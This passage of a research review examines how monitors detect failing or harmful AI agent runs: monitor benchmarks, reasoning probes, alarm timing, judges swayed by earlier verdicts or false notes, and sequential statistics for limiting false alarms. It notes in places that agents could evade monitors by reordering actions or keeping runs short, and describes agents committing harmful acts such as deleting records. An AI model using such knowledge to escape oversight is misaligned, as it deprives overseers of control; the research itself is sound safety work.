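| Monitor | First 40% of the steps before the act | All steps before the act |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Most monitors improve greatly as the unethical act approaches. Early scores are low mainly because the monitors flag so few runs. Gemma3-27B's F1 of 0.26, for example, means that it flagged only about one unethical run in six. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o both scored above 0.667 at the 40% mark, which usually covers only two or three steps, so even those steps must contain some clues about which runs are unethical. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage because it wrote the runs.

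GPT-4o did worse with more evidence. It missed at most about a third of the unethical runs at the 40% mark, but 61% when it had every step before the act. One possible reason is that a longer series of orderly steps looks more like proper procedure.

Even the better-scoring models would make many mistakes in practice, where unethical runs are much rarer than in the benchmark. *PreAct-Bench* recalculated precision on the assumption that 8% of runs are unethical, a figure taken from the share of user requests to chatbots that are malicious. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical runs, but at that rate 35% of its alarms would be correct. If 1% of runs were unethical, about 6% of its alarms would be correct. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test but missed 31% of unethical runs. None of the seven models compared missed 25% or less of the unethical runs while also being correct in at least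 70% of its alarms.

### Reading a model's reasoning before it answers

A monitor can read a model's written reasoning before any harm occurs. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether this reasoning can be used to predict if the model will refuse or comply with a harmful request. They used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three standard collections of harmful requests. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from there, so they had an outcome for each partial text.

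Their main monitor was a linear probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations at the end of each sentence. They compared it with language models, trained text classifiers and seven graduate students. Given the complete reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B, the probe had F1 scores of 69, 71 and 74 out of 100 on the three collections, while the best text classifiers and language models in the same comparison reached 52, 52 and 65. A small neural network trained on the same activations did worse than the linear probe at every training size. The students who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, partly because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

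The probe's advantage was less consistent on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. For two of the five models, a text classifier that scored each paragraph separately ranked the answers slightly or clearly better than the probe did.

Chan and colleagues then gave the probe only the first part of the reasoning and had it predict the answer the model would give later. For an answer 50 sentences ahead, the probe's F1 was about 50 to 60 when it had 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, but only 35 to 40 when it had five or fewer. Probes trained on finished reasoning did better than probes trained specifically to predict later answers, which suggests that the model often settles on an answer well before it stops writing.

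F1 rose almost linearly with the share of the reasoning available, from about 50 at the start to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning. But the starting score of 50 must come from the request, because the model hasn't reasoned yet. Some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, just as some coding tasks are more likely to fail. The rise of 25 to 30 points is therefore better evidence of what the reasoning adds.

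The same problem appears in newer work on agents. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) scores runs from the model's internal states. In one test case, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the score passes the alarm threshold at the request, before the agent has done anything. According to the paper, the same evidence appears in runs that end in a refusal, which count as safe. An alarm at that point is as early as possible, but it reflects the user's request rather than the agent's conduct.

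The results of Chan and colleagues also come from a narrow setting. The models had received no further safety training after learning to reason, and the study tested only refusal. When an agent accepts a harmless task and does damage while carrying it out, the request contains no sign of the harm to come.

### Why an alarm's timing needs its own measure

A monitor can flag every bad run but do so too late to prevent harm. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures *lead*, the share of a failed run that remains when the first alarm sounds. Lead is averaged over all failed runs, and a run without an alarm counts as zero. The paper tests monitors for task failure on four benchmarks and sets each alarm threshold to allow false alarms in about 10% of successful runs.

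One of the simpler methods, which measures how unusual a run's mix of actions is, flagged every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with a lead of only 0.042 to 0.082. In a run of 37 steps, the average length on TerminalBench, a lead of that size leaves two or three steps.

Huang and colleagues trained versions of their monitor to predict failure over different horizons. On TerminalBench, the version that predicts failure within the next three steps flagged 96% of failed runs with a lead of 0.22. The version that predicts failure at any later point flagged 88% with a lead of 0.62. But they tested the monitor only on tasks that also appear in the training data, so the second version may raise early alarms simply because it has learned which tasks agents usually fail.

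Lead also measures the time left until the end of the run, which may not be what matters. In the 40-step billing run, the agent deletes the customer records at step 31. An alarm at step 30 could prevent the deletion and has a lead of 0.25, but an alarm at step 32 still has a lead of 0.20 even though the records are already gone. For harm, the useful measure is the number of steps between the alarm and the damaging act, reported with the share of harmful runs that never trigger an alarm in time.

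*SafetyDrift* (2026) comes closer to this. It describes the state of a run by how much data the agent has exposed, how powerful its tools have become and how easily someone could reverse its actions. It treats the run as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. A violation is a state that the chain never leaves, and the monitor looks up the chance that the run will end there. The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. Many of the warnings could still have come only one step ahead, too late for a person to respond.

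Researchers can also measure an alarm's timing against the mistake that caused the task to fail. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to follow a team of agents and decide at each step whether to raise an alarm. The alarm should come at the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction could have turned failure into success. The paper's formula requires only that some correct action at that step could still lead to success. Taken literally, it would select the first step of almost any solvable task, so in practice the definition depends on judges agreeing that the step contains a real mistake.

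The model identified the exact step much more reliably than larger general models. Its Exact-F1, which gives credit only for the right step, was 66, compared with 47 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the others. When it raised an alarm in a failed run, it was off by 0.59 steps on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was off by 1.77. It raised false alarms in 2.4% of good runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

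These measures show how accurately a monitor locates an error, but not how quickly it reacts. A monitor may identify the current step or any earlier one as the error, so one that raises an alarm at step 20 and correctly identifies step 12 gets full marks despite being eight steps late. The average distance also treats an alarm two steps early and one two steps late as equally good.

*CatchBench* (2026) scores failure predictions at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each run, which shows whether a method can detect failure early or needs to see the end of the run. A live monitor can't locate the 25% mark, however, because the run's total length isn't known yet.

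### Where built tests put the harm

Real cases of serious harm are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, so researchers mostly write or alter runs to get enough examples. How early harm appears in these runs therefore depends partly on how the researchers made them.

In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5-mini had the hidden aim before it wrote the first step, and the early steps serve that aim. An automated rating of how strongly the steps relate to the aim reached 79% in the unethical runs, about twice the level in the ethical ones. The billing agent had no such aim when it started, so no monitor could have found one in its first seven steps. When the motive or opportunity arises partway through a run, harm is probably harder to foresee than it is in the benchmark.

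The short runs may bias the results in the other direction. In a real run of several hundred steps, an agent might prepare for much longer and leave more traces, or it might take a few important steps among many routine ones. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that nobody knows how the difficulty changes with the distance between the preparation and the act.

Zhang and colleagues made some of their failed runs by replacing one step of a successful run with a faulty one and letting the agents continue. The replaced step could be any from the second to the second-last. If each was equally likely to be chosen, the inserted mistakes would come about halfway through the run on average, whereas the median decisive step in the 47 failed coding runs described earlier came 28% of the way through. They also discarded altered runs in which the agents recovered, although a real monitor would have to decide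 whether to interrupt such runs.

The available comparison gives little sign that inserted mistakes are easier to notice than natural ones. The model found the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs from its own data set and 57.7% of those from an outside collection called Who&When. That collection contains only failed runs, so it can't show whether the low false alarm rate would hold elsewhere.

An agent that knows it is being watched might choose the order of its actions, and test cases with a fixed order would not show how often that happens.

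### Misjudging a complete record

On *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it saw every step before the harmful act, and between 0.95 and 1.00 when it also saw the act. Missing evidence explains part of that gap. But people who read a sample of the same partial runs scored 0.91, which suggests that GPT-4o also made poor use of the evidence it had. This comparison is rough, because the researchers removed the weakest annotators, and people scored only 0.76 to 0.86 on the complete runs.

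Other experiments show that judges can err even when they have all the evidence. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether an AI judge's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code samples, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The items were unrelated, so the earlier answers should not have affected the later ones.

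The history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of the comparisons. The average shift was only about five percentage points because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. Ignoring direction, the chance of a given answer moved by an average of 17 points after mostly "no" answers and 11 points after mostly "yes" answers. Judges shifted about twice as much on items they had been unsure about. A history of five answers had about as much effect as a history of fifty.

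Temkit concludes that a history of verdicts generally pushes judges toward "no", but some of the paper's own figures contradict this. In a fresh conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano's average chance of answering "yes" on the code samples was 13%. The reported 30-point shift after an evenly split history can't be toward "no", because the chance couldn't fall by more than 13 points. When Temkit measured the probabilities directly, both kinds of one-sided history raised the chance of "yes". The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that a history changes verdicts than it does for the direction of the change.

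A monitor that scores a run step by step in one continuing conversation builds up such a history. By the end of the billing agent's reading phase, it would have given twelve reassuring verdicts in a row. Unlike meals and code samples, the steps of a run bear on each other, so earlier steps should have some influence on later scores. How much a clean beginning should count depends on the agent. But the experiment suggests that the monitor's earlier verdicts also influence its later ones, separately from the steps themselves. When Temkit replaced the fifty earlier judgments with plain factual questions, the shift shrank to about a sixth of its size for GPT-4.1 Nano and to less than half for Llama 3.2 3B.

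An outside opinion can mislead even a judge that checks the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges the complete record of each run and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They recorded each judge's normal verdict, then repeated the evaluation with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

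After seeing the false note, judges overturned up to 40% of correct original verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the run because the expert had failed it. The two Claude judges followed this pattern of finding the right answer and then deferring in 67% and 75% of the verdicts they wrongly changed. Smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon.

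The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in the evaluations where they investigated for more turns. This may be partly because harder cases need more checking and leave more room for doubt. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

This matters for companies that use a quick monitor to select runs for closer review. If the quick monitor judges a run from its first steps and passes its label along, a mistake caused by missing evidence can remain even after a review of the full record. Brown and colleagues found that notes attributed to another AI judge had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than notes attributed to an expert.

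The position of evidence in a record can also matter. Liu and colleagues, whose work Temkit cites, found that language models use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at its beginning or end. Position seems to matter less for earlier verdicts. In a test of two models, five one-sided verdicts had about the same effect whether they came at the start of a fifty-question conversation, came at the end or were spread throughout. Monitors can do worse on long records than on short ones, so a test on short runs may overstate how well a monitor will handle long ones.

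### What the remedies cost

Judging every item in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier verdicts, and Temkit recommends it for important decisions. It takes more computation, because the system can't reuse its processing of the earlier text. For an agent's run, it also discards the connections between steps. *PreAct-Bench* examined the reasoning of models that had missed unethical runs and found that a common fault was "local myopia", in which the model approved each step by itself and overlooked the pattern. A monitor that scored the steps separately would have the same fault by design.

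Chan and colleagues ran the same classifiers on whole reasoning texts and on each paragraph separately. Compared with judging the whole text, flagging it if any paragraph looked unsafe changed F1 by two points or less. Taking a majority vote of the paragraphs made no real difference for some models, but it lowered F1 from 47 to 38 for the 14-billion-parameter model. A majority vote is a poor rule for detecting harm in any case, because one bad step among forty is enough to make a run harmful.

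At each step, a monitor could reread the whole run so far without seeing its own earlier verdicts. This should avoid most of the effect that Temkit found, but the monitor would have to read the early steps many times, and each reading is another chance for a false alarm.

Temkit also suggests mixing items that probably deserve a "yes" with items that probably deserve a "no", but the evidence for this is weak. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose steadily, as it would have with a perfect judge. In any case, a monitor can't shuffle the steps of a run.

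Brown and colleagues tried four ways of protecting the judge, Sonnet 4.6, from the misleading note. Because the note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong. The table shows how often the note led the judge to change a correct verdict to a wrong one, and how often it led to the reverse.

| Protection | Correct verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected |
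|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The simple instruction prevented the most harm, but it also removed more than half of the corrections. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the judge is right to begin with. Suppose the judge assesses 100 runs and always receives a note that contradicts it. If it would have been right about 80 of them, it gets about 72 right without the instruction and 78 with it. If it would have been right about only 50, it gets 56 right without the instruction and between 53 and 54 with it.

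These results are probably optimistic, because Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction and the guidance knowing what kind of note the judge would receive. They also found that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, while the rest were mostly deference that happened to give the right answer. A company could instead have the second reviewer record a verdict before seeing the first monitor's label, and then investigate any disagreement. None of the four protections worked this way, so this approach is untested here.

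## How can a run be checked at every step without false alarms piling up?

A monitor that checks a run at every step has a new chance to raise a false alarm each time. Suppose each check wrongly flags 5% of good runs, independently of the other checks. The probability that a good run passes 20 checks is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the false alarm rate for the whole run is 64%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a rate of 23% after 5 checks and 40% after 10. Over the 40 steps of the billing run, the rate would reach 87%.

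Real checks depend on each other, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, 20 checks can falsely flag anywhere from 5% of good runs, when every check flags the same ones, to all of them, when every check flags different ones. An overseer who plans exactly 20 checks can allow each one a false alarm rate of 0.25%, which keeps the total at or below 5% however the checks overlap. But thresholds that strict miss many failing runs, and nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will take.

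*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often repeated checks raise false alarms in a system that uses an AI judge to grade other models' output. Nothing had changed in any of the streams of results, but a standard significance test, repeated as new results arrived, raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one data set and 67% from another. An e-process raised false alarms on 3%.

### Wald's sequential test

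In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which lets an inspector check the evidence after every observation. The test compares two hypotheses, here that a run is failing and that it is good, and keeps a running total of how much better the first explains the observations so far.

Suppose a warning sign, such as a command that ends in an error, has a 30% chance of appearing at each step of a failing run and a 10% chance at each step of a good run, independently of the other steps. The evidence starts at 1. Each step with the sign multiplies it by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each step without the sign multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. These factors are likelihood ratios, inverted from the earlier examples so that high values point to failure. If the first three steps all show the sign, the evidence is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

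Wald's test has an upper threshold, at which the inspector declares a failure, and a lower one, at which the inspector declares the run good. For a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, the thresholds are approximately

upper = (1 - 0.20)/0.05 = 16

lower = 0.20/(1 - 0.05) = 0.21

Any prefix whose evidence has reached 16 is at least 16 times as common among failing runs as among good ones. If the evidence reaches 16 in 80% of failing runs, it does so in at most 80%/16 = 5% of good runs.

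Two thresholds make the test fast. *agent-risk* (2026), which treats each whole run as one observation, notes that Wald's method approaches the smallest possible average number of observations as the permitted error rates fall. But the lower threshold suits harm monitoring poorly. After seven steps without a sign, the evidence falls to 0.17, and the inspector would stop watching one step before the billing agent finds the password.

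A monitor for harm can drop the lower threshold and keep watching until the run ends. More failing runs, perhaps all, may then reach the upper threshold, so it has to rise to 100%/5% = 20.

### Evidence that an overseer can read at any time

The evidence in this example is an *e-process*. On good runs, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, which is a moment an overseer picks using only what has happened so far. At each step of a good run, a sign appears with probability 0.1 and triples the evidence. Otherwise, the evidence is multiplied by 0.78. The expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the evidence stays the same on average.

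*Ville's inequality* turns this property into a limit on false alarms:

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α on a good run) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If an overseer stops each run when the evidence first reaches 20, at most 5% of good runs will be stopped this way. If more than 5% were, the average evidence across good runs at the stopping time would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which the definition rules out. The argument doesn't depend on the number of checks, so the limit holds for 20 steps or 20,000.

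With these numbers, the alarm sounds if the third sign comes by step 4, the fourth by step 9, the fifth by step 14, the sixth by step 20, and so on. Over 40 steps, direct calculation gives a false alarm rate of 2.9%, and the monitor catches 87% of failing runs, 62% of them by step 20. On failing runs, the logarithm of the evidence grows by 0.154 per step on average. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the average wait is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by this growth rate, which here is 3.00/0.154, or about 20 steps.

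A quiet start can delay an alarm. After twelve steps without a sign, the evidence has fallen to 0.05, and reaching 20 takes six signs in a row instead of three. This delay is reasonable if the sign could easily have appeared during those twelve steps, but not if the agent was only reading files and could hardly have triggered it.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM, a method that adds up risk scores but never lets the total fall below zero, so an agent can't build up credit through a long harmless opening. But the total restarts many times, so a good run will probably cross any fixed threshold if it lasts long enough. Ville's inequality doesn't apply, so *CURA* had to set the threshold from finished successful runs.

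### When good runs begin with warning signs

Agents often make errors while they explore. Suppose each of the first ten steps has a 30% chance of showing a sign in any run, and the chance falls to 10% in good runs only afterwards. A monitor that still multiplies the evidence by 3 when a sign appears and by 0.78 when none does no longer has an e-process. In a good run, the expected multiplier for each of those ten steps is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.78 = 1.44, so the expected evidence grows by 44% a step and about 40-fold over the ten steps. By direct calculation, 28% of good runs would trigger an alarm in that time, compared with 1% if signs were as rare as the monitor assumes.

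Using a separate ratio for each step fixes this. During the first ten steps, a sign is equally common in good and failing runs, so its ratio is 0.30/0.30 = 1, and so is the ratio for its absence. The evidence therefore stays at 1 until step 11, when the monitor starts multiplying it by 3 if a sign appears and by 0.78 if not. The false alarm limit of 5% holds again, but no alarm can come before step 13. This delay loses no information, because the early signs were unrelated to the outcome.

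Correcting for the step number isn't always enough, because signs can come in clusters. Suppose signs appear in 10% of a good run's steps overall, but half of them are followed by another, because the agent tries a failed command again. After a sign, the expected multiplier on a good run is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 1.89. The ratio therefore has to depend on everything the monitor has seen in the run. If x_t is what the monitor observes at step t, the update is

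E_t = E_{t-1} × P(x_t | earlier steps, failing run) / P(x_t | earlier steps, good run)

Polson and colleagues show that this product is a martingale on good runs. This holds however the steps depend on one another, as long as the probabilities for good runs are correct.

An overseer who knows those probabilities only roughly can still keep the guarantee by choosing cautious values. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) considers monitors whose false alarm limit holds for every process within a stated range. In the example, suppose the sign's rate on good runs could be anything up to 15%. Using 15% makes the multipliers 2 and 0.82, and the limit then holds at any lower rate too. However, the expected wait for an alarm on a failing run roughly doubles, from 20 steps to 42.

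*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way. Its monitor also multiplies evidence up or down based on a yes-or-no sign and raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, but it can't raise one before step 50. On good runs, the sign's rate may exceed a reference level at some steps, as long as its average since the start stays below that level from step 50 onwards. In the example with ten noisy opening steps, the average on good runs has fallen to 14% by step 50, so a reference level of 14% would be safe. The method suits long runs and could not have stopped the billing run, which lasted only 40 steps.

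Chen and colleagues learned their warning sign, a combination of signals such as repeated failed actions, from 180 runs of a coding agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B. On 120 other tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 good ones, saving 34% of the tokens. The settings would have limited false alarms to 11% if the learned rates had been exact. The observed rate was 13.6%, but 22 good runs are too few to distinguish the two rates.

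### Learning the ratio from finished runs

For most agents, nobody knows how common each observation is at each point in good and failing runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio from finished runs and sets a threshold that allows for errors in the estimate. The method starts with a verifier, any program that scores a run after each action. The developer collects runs with known outcomes and randomly splits them in half.

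The first half provides the ratio. For each step, the developer trains a simple classifier that takes all the scores up to that step and estimates the chance of success, g. Bayes' rule converts this into evidence of failure by dividing out the agent's overall success rate, π:

M_t = ((1 - g)/g) × (π/(1 - π))

If the agent succeeds in 60% of its runs and the classifier gives this run a 30% chance of success, then M = (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5. Each step has its own classifier, so a low score that is normal at step 3 doesn't count against the run, while the same score at step 30 may. Each classifier takes the whole score history as input, so it can also allow for clusters.

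The ratio also reflects how long the run has lasted, because each classifier is trained only on runs that reached its step. In the earlier example of 100 runs, 45 failing runs and 25 successful ones were still going at step 20. If the scores were uninformative, M would be 1.8 for each of those runs.

If these ratios were exact, sounding an alarm when M reaches 1/α would keep the false alarm rate per run at or below α. Because they are estimates, the developer instead sets the threshold from the second half of the data, recording the highest value M reached in each good run. A good run triggers an alarm exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, so comparing the two once per run covers every step.

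With 59 good runs and α = δ = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the 59 maxima. Here α is the permitted false alarm rate, and δ is the permitted chance that the calibration sample was misleading. If more than 5% of all good runs exceeded some level, the chance that none of the 59 did would be below 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. With 58 good runs the corresponding figure is 5.1%, which is above δ, so the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. In general, the number of good runs n has to satisfy

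n ≥ log δ / log(1 - α)

The developer needs more than those 59 runs, because they only set the threshold and learning the ratio takes other runs. The two error allowances also add up, so α = δ = 0.05 limits the overall false alarm rate to 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues split the total nine to one between α and δ. For an overall limit of 5%, that split requires 116 good runs in the second half.

The runs also have to be independent. Ten successful attempts at the same task may be so similar that they provide little more evidence than one. Gao therefore counts independent groups of runs. Even a 10% limit needs 29 such groups, but one of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates business software through a browser, had only 23.

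Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, using verifiers whose average AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.70. The false alarm rate stayed within the limit on all six. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with the false alarm limit set at 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of good ones. A threshold on the raw scores, calibrated in the same way, caught 36% and flagged 12%. Part of the gap is probably because the raw-score threshold flagged far fewer good runs than the limit allowed.

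The savings look less impressive when compared with skipping problems at random. On the MATH benchmark, stopping runs at the alarm cut token use to 84% of the original and accuracy from 57% to 49%. Randomly skipping 16% of the problems would save as many tokens on average and leave an accuracy of 48%. The best trade-off that Sadhuka and colleagues report on any dataset, 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens, is clearly better than random skipping. Many of the alarms on MATH came after the first action, and the paper doesn't compare attempts at the same problem, so the verifier may have been recognising hard problems rather than runs that were going wrong.

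Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested the method independently in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). When they skipped the second half of the procedure and raised alarms at 1/α, the false alarm rate for one of two models exceeded its limit, whether that limit was set at 5% or 10%. With the calibrated threshold, the rate stayed within the limit. The guarantee therefore comes from setting the threshold using the maxima of good runs, and the learned ratio mainly helps catch more failures.

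How much it helps depends on the data. Schirmer and colleagues found that one calibrated threshold on the raw score caught about as many wrong mathematical answers and flagged them earlier, about halfway through the solution. They acknowledge that a single threshold ignores how scores may change with the step number. A single threshold may work well where a verifier's scores mean much the same throughout a solution, but an agent that explores before it commits is a harder case.

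### A budget of lost successes

Ruan and colleagues turned their activation probes into a rule for stopping runs, which they call an abort cascade. The probes check the agent after each of its first six rounds, and a run that fails any check ends there. The owner chooses what share of successful runs must pass all six checks. A target of 90% caps the false alarm rate at 10%.

Even if each check meets the target, all the checks together may not. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs through, the pair lets through 98% if both stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. With six such checks, the share could be as low as 88%.

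Ruan and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each round on the share of successful runs that can be lost, between 0% and 15%. The developer uses a set of finished runs to find thresholds that meet these limits with 95% confidence, then tries all 46,656 combinations of limits on a second set of runs. The developer chooses the combination that saves the most tokens among those that keep a share of successful runs at least two percentage points above the target.

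The table shows the average savings on a third set of runs. The cascade does better than a single check because it can use little of the budget in rounds where the probe is weak.

| Agent's task and model | Best single check, 90% target | Cascade, 90% target | Cascade, 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 31.6% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 6.9% |
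| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 14.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 11.3% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 12.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 26.4% |

These results have no formal guarantee, because the search picks one candidate from thousands, and that candidate may have scored best by luck. In 20 repetitions with one model on TextCraft, the cascade missed its target up to 12 times without a safety margin in the search and up to 4 times with the two-point margin.

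To get a guarantee, the developer freezes the chosen cascade and applies it to successful runs that were not used in the search. If it stops none of 299 such runs, the developer can be 95% confident that it keeps at least 99% of successes, because 0.99^299 is just below 5%. A 98% target takes 149 runs. If the cascade stops one successful run, certifying 99% takes 473. These are counts of successful runs only, so the total number of runs needed is higher when the agent often fails. In another environment, ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 22% of its attempts, so collecting 299 successes would take about 1,350 runs.

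A certified cascade can still stop the runs that would have solved the tasks an owner cares about most. The agent solved one of the two Django tasks described earlier in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A rule that stops every attempt at the second task cuts half the runs and meets a 90% target by keeping nine of the ten successes, but the second bug never gets fixed. If the probes mainly detect hard tasks, the cascade will likewise lose successes mostly on those tasks.

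### What the guarantees leave out

The calibrated guarantees assume that future good runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Kumar and colleagues tested this with an agent that operates a desktop computer. With false alarms limited to 10% of good runs, their monitor caught 42% of failing runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and flagged 6.6% of good ones. When they gave the agent a stronger model for planning, the same threshold produced three times as many false alarms because the agent's successful runs looked different. After a model update, a developer therefore needs to reset the threshold using new successful runs before relying on the limit.

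New tasks can have the same effect. Gao monitored an agent for signs that it would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. On new tasks, thresholds meant to flag 10% of safe cases instead flagged between 18.7% and 20.0% of them. If the new tasks had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been below 0.2%.

The limit also applies to the average over all tasks, so someone who uses the agent for only one kind of task may see far more false alarms. At a stricter threshold, one of Gao's monitors flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack, although there were few cases for each program.

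Even with a guarantee for each run, false alarms can add up across many runs. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) points out that such a guarantee limits their expected number to the number of runs times α, the limit on each good run's chance of a false alarm. A company with 1,000 good runs a day and a 5% limit could average up to 50 false alarms a day.

None of these limits ensures that the monitor catches failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies them all. Schirmer and colleagues show that a developer can instead set the threshold to limit missed failures, but must then accept however many false alarms result. Kumar and colleagues add that an agent trying to avoid detection could easily suppress several of their warning signs, for example by keeping its runs short.

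The chance that a flagged run is good depends on how common failures are as well as on the false alarm rate, as it did for the monitors in *PreAct-Bench*. In the warning-sign example, 97% of the alarms over 40 steps are correct if half of all runs fail, but only 23% are correct if 1% fail.

The two numbers can differ just as much in the other direction. In an invented example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a calibrated verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. If we stop every run whose chance is below 1%, 99.5% of the stopped runs would have failed. But successes are so rare that the stopped runs still include about half of them, so the false alarm rate is about 50%.

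For the same reason, evidence of 20 doesn't mean that the odds of failure are 20 to 1. If 1% of runs fail, the odds start at 1 to 99, and evidence of 20 raises the chance of failure only to 17%. Ville's inequality limits false alarms at any threshold but doesn't indicate which threshold is best. For a decision at a single moment, Polson and colleagues show that the cheapest threshold is

(share of good runs × cost of a false alarm) / (share of failing runs × cost of a miss)

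If 1% of runs fail and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, an overseer should wait to raise an alarm until the evidence is 99 times as likely to come from a failing run as from a successful one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 10.

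## Does it matter why an evaluation stopped when it did?

A developer who gives an agent 500 tasks can check the score after each one and stop whenever the result seems clear. Statisticians call it *optional stopping* when someone decides to stop collecting evidence based on what the evidence shows so far, and they have disagreed since the 1950s about how much harm it does. In agent evaluations, the order of the tasks can do more harm than the decision to stop.

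### Looking until the result is significant

A significance test at the 5% level, used once to compare two equally good agents, will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The error rate rises if the developer repeats the test as results come in and stops at the first significant one. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated a rate of 14.2% after 5 equally spaced tests, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives 19% for 10 tests and 25% for 20. The rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

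The rate for 20 looks is well below the 64% calculated earlier for independent checks, because each look includes all the earlier data. The rate keeps rising with more looks because the test divides the difference by its standard error, and that ratio keeps fluctuating as the data grow. Each time the data grow tenfold, nine tenths of them are new, so the ratio has an almost independent chance of crossing the threshold.

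These figures assume normally distributed measurements. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated pass-or-fail results tested after every observation, and found error rates of about 17% within 50 observations and 23% within 100. These rates are lower because a count of passes can only be a whole number, which makes most of the tests stricter than their nominal 5%.

The usual correction is a stricter threshold at each look. Pocock calculated that the overall error rate stays at 5% with thresholds of 1.58% for 5 looks, 1.06% for 10 and 0.75% for 20. The developer has to fix the number of looks in advance. A later method, alpha spending, removes that requirement, but the decision to look still must not depend on the results. An e-process allows a look after every task.

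Medicine was slow to adopt such rules. In a survey of 40 cancer trials that Pocock reports, 33 had analysed their results before the end, but most of those that answered a further question had no stopping rule. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, American and European regulators endorsed planned corrections in 1998.

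### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

The correction has the odd consequence that the same data can be significant or inconclusive depending on how many looks were planned. In one of Pocock's examples, 34% of patients responded to one drug combination and 53% to another. This difference would have been significant in a single test at the end, with a p-value of about 0.04. But the example assumed five looks, which lowered the threshold to 0.0158, so the result was inconclusive.

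Many Bayesians regard this as a fault in significance testing. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation" (quoted by Rouder, 2014, in *Optional stopping*).

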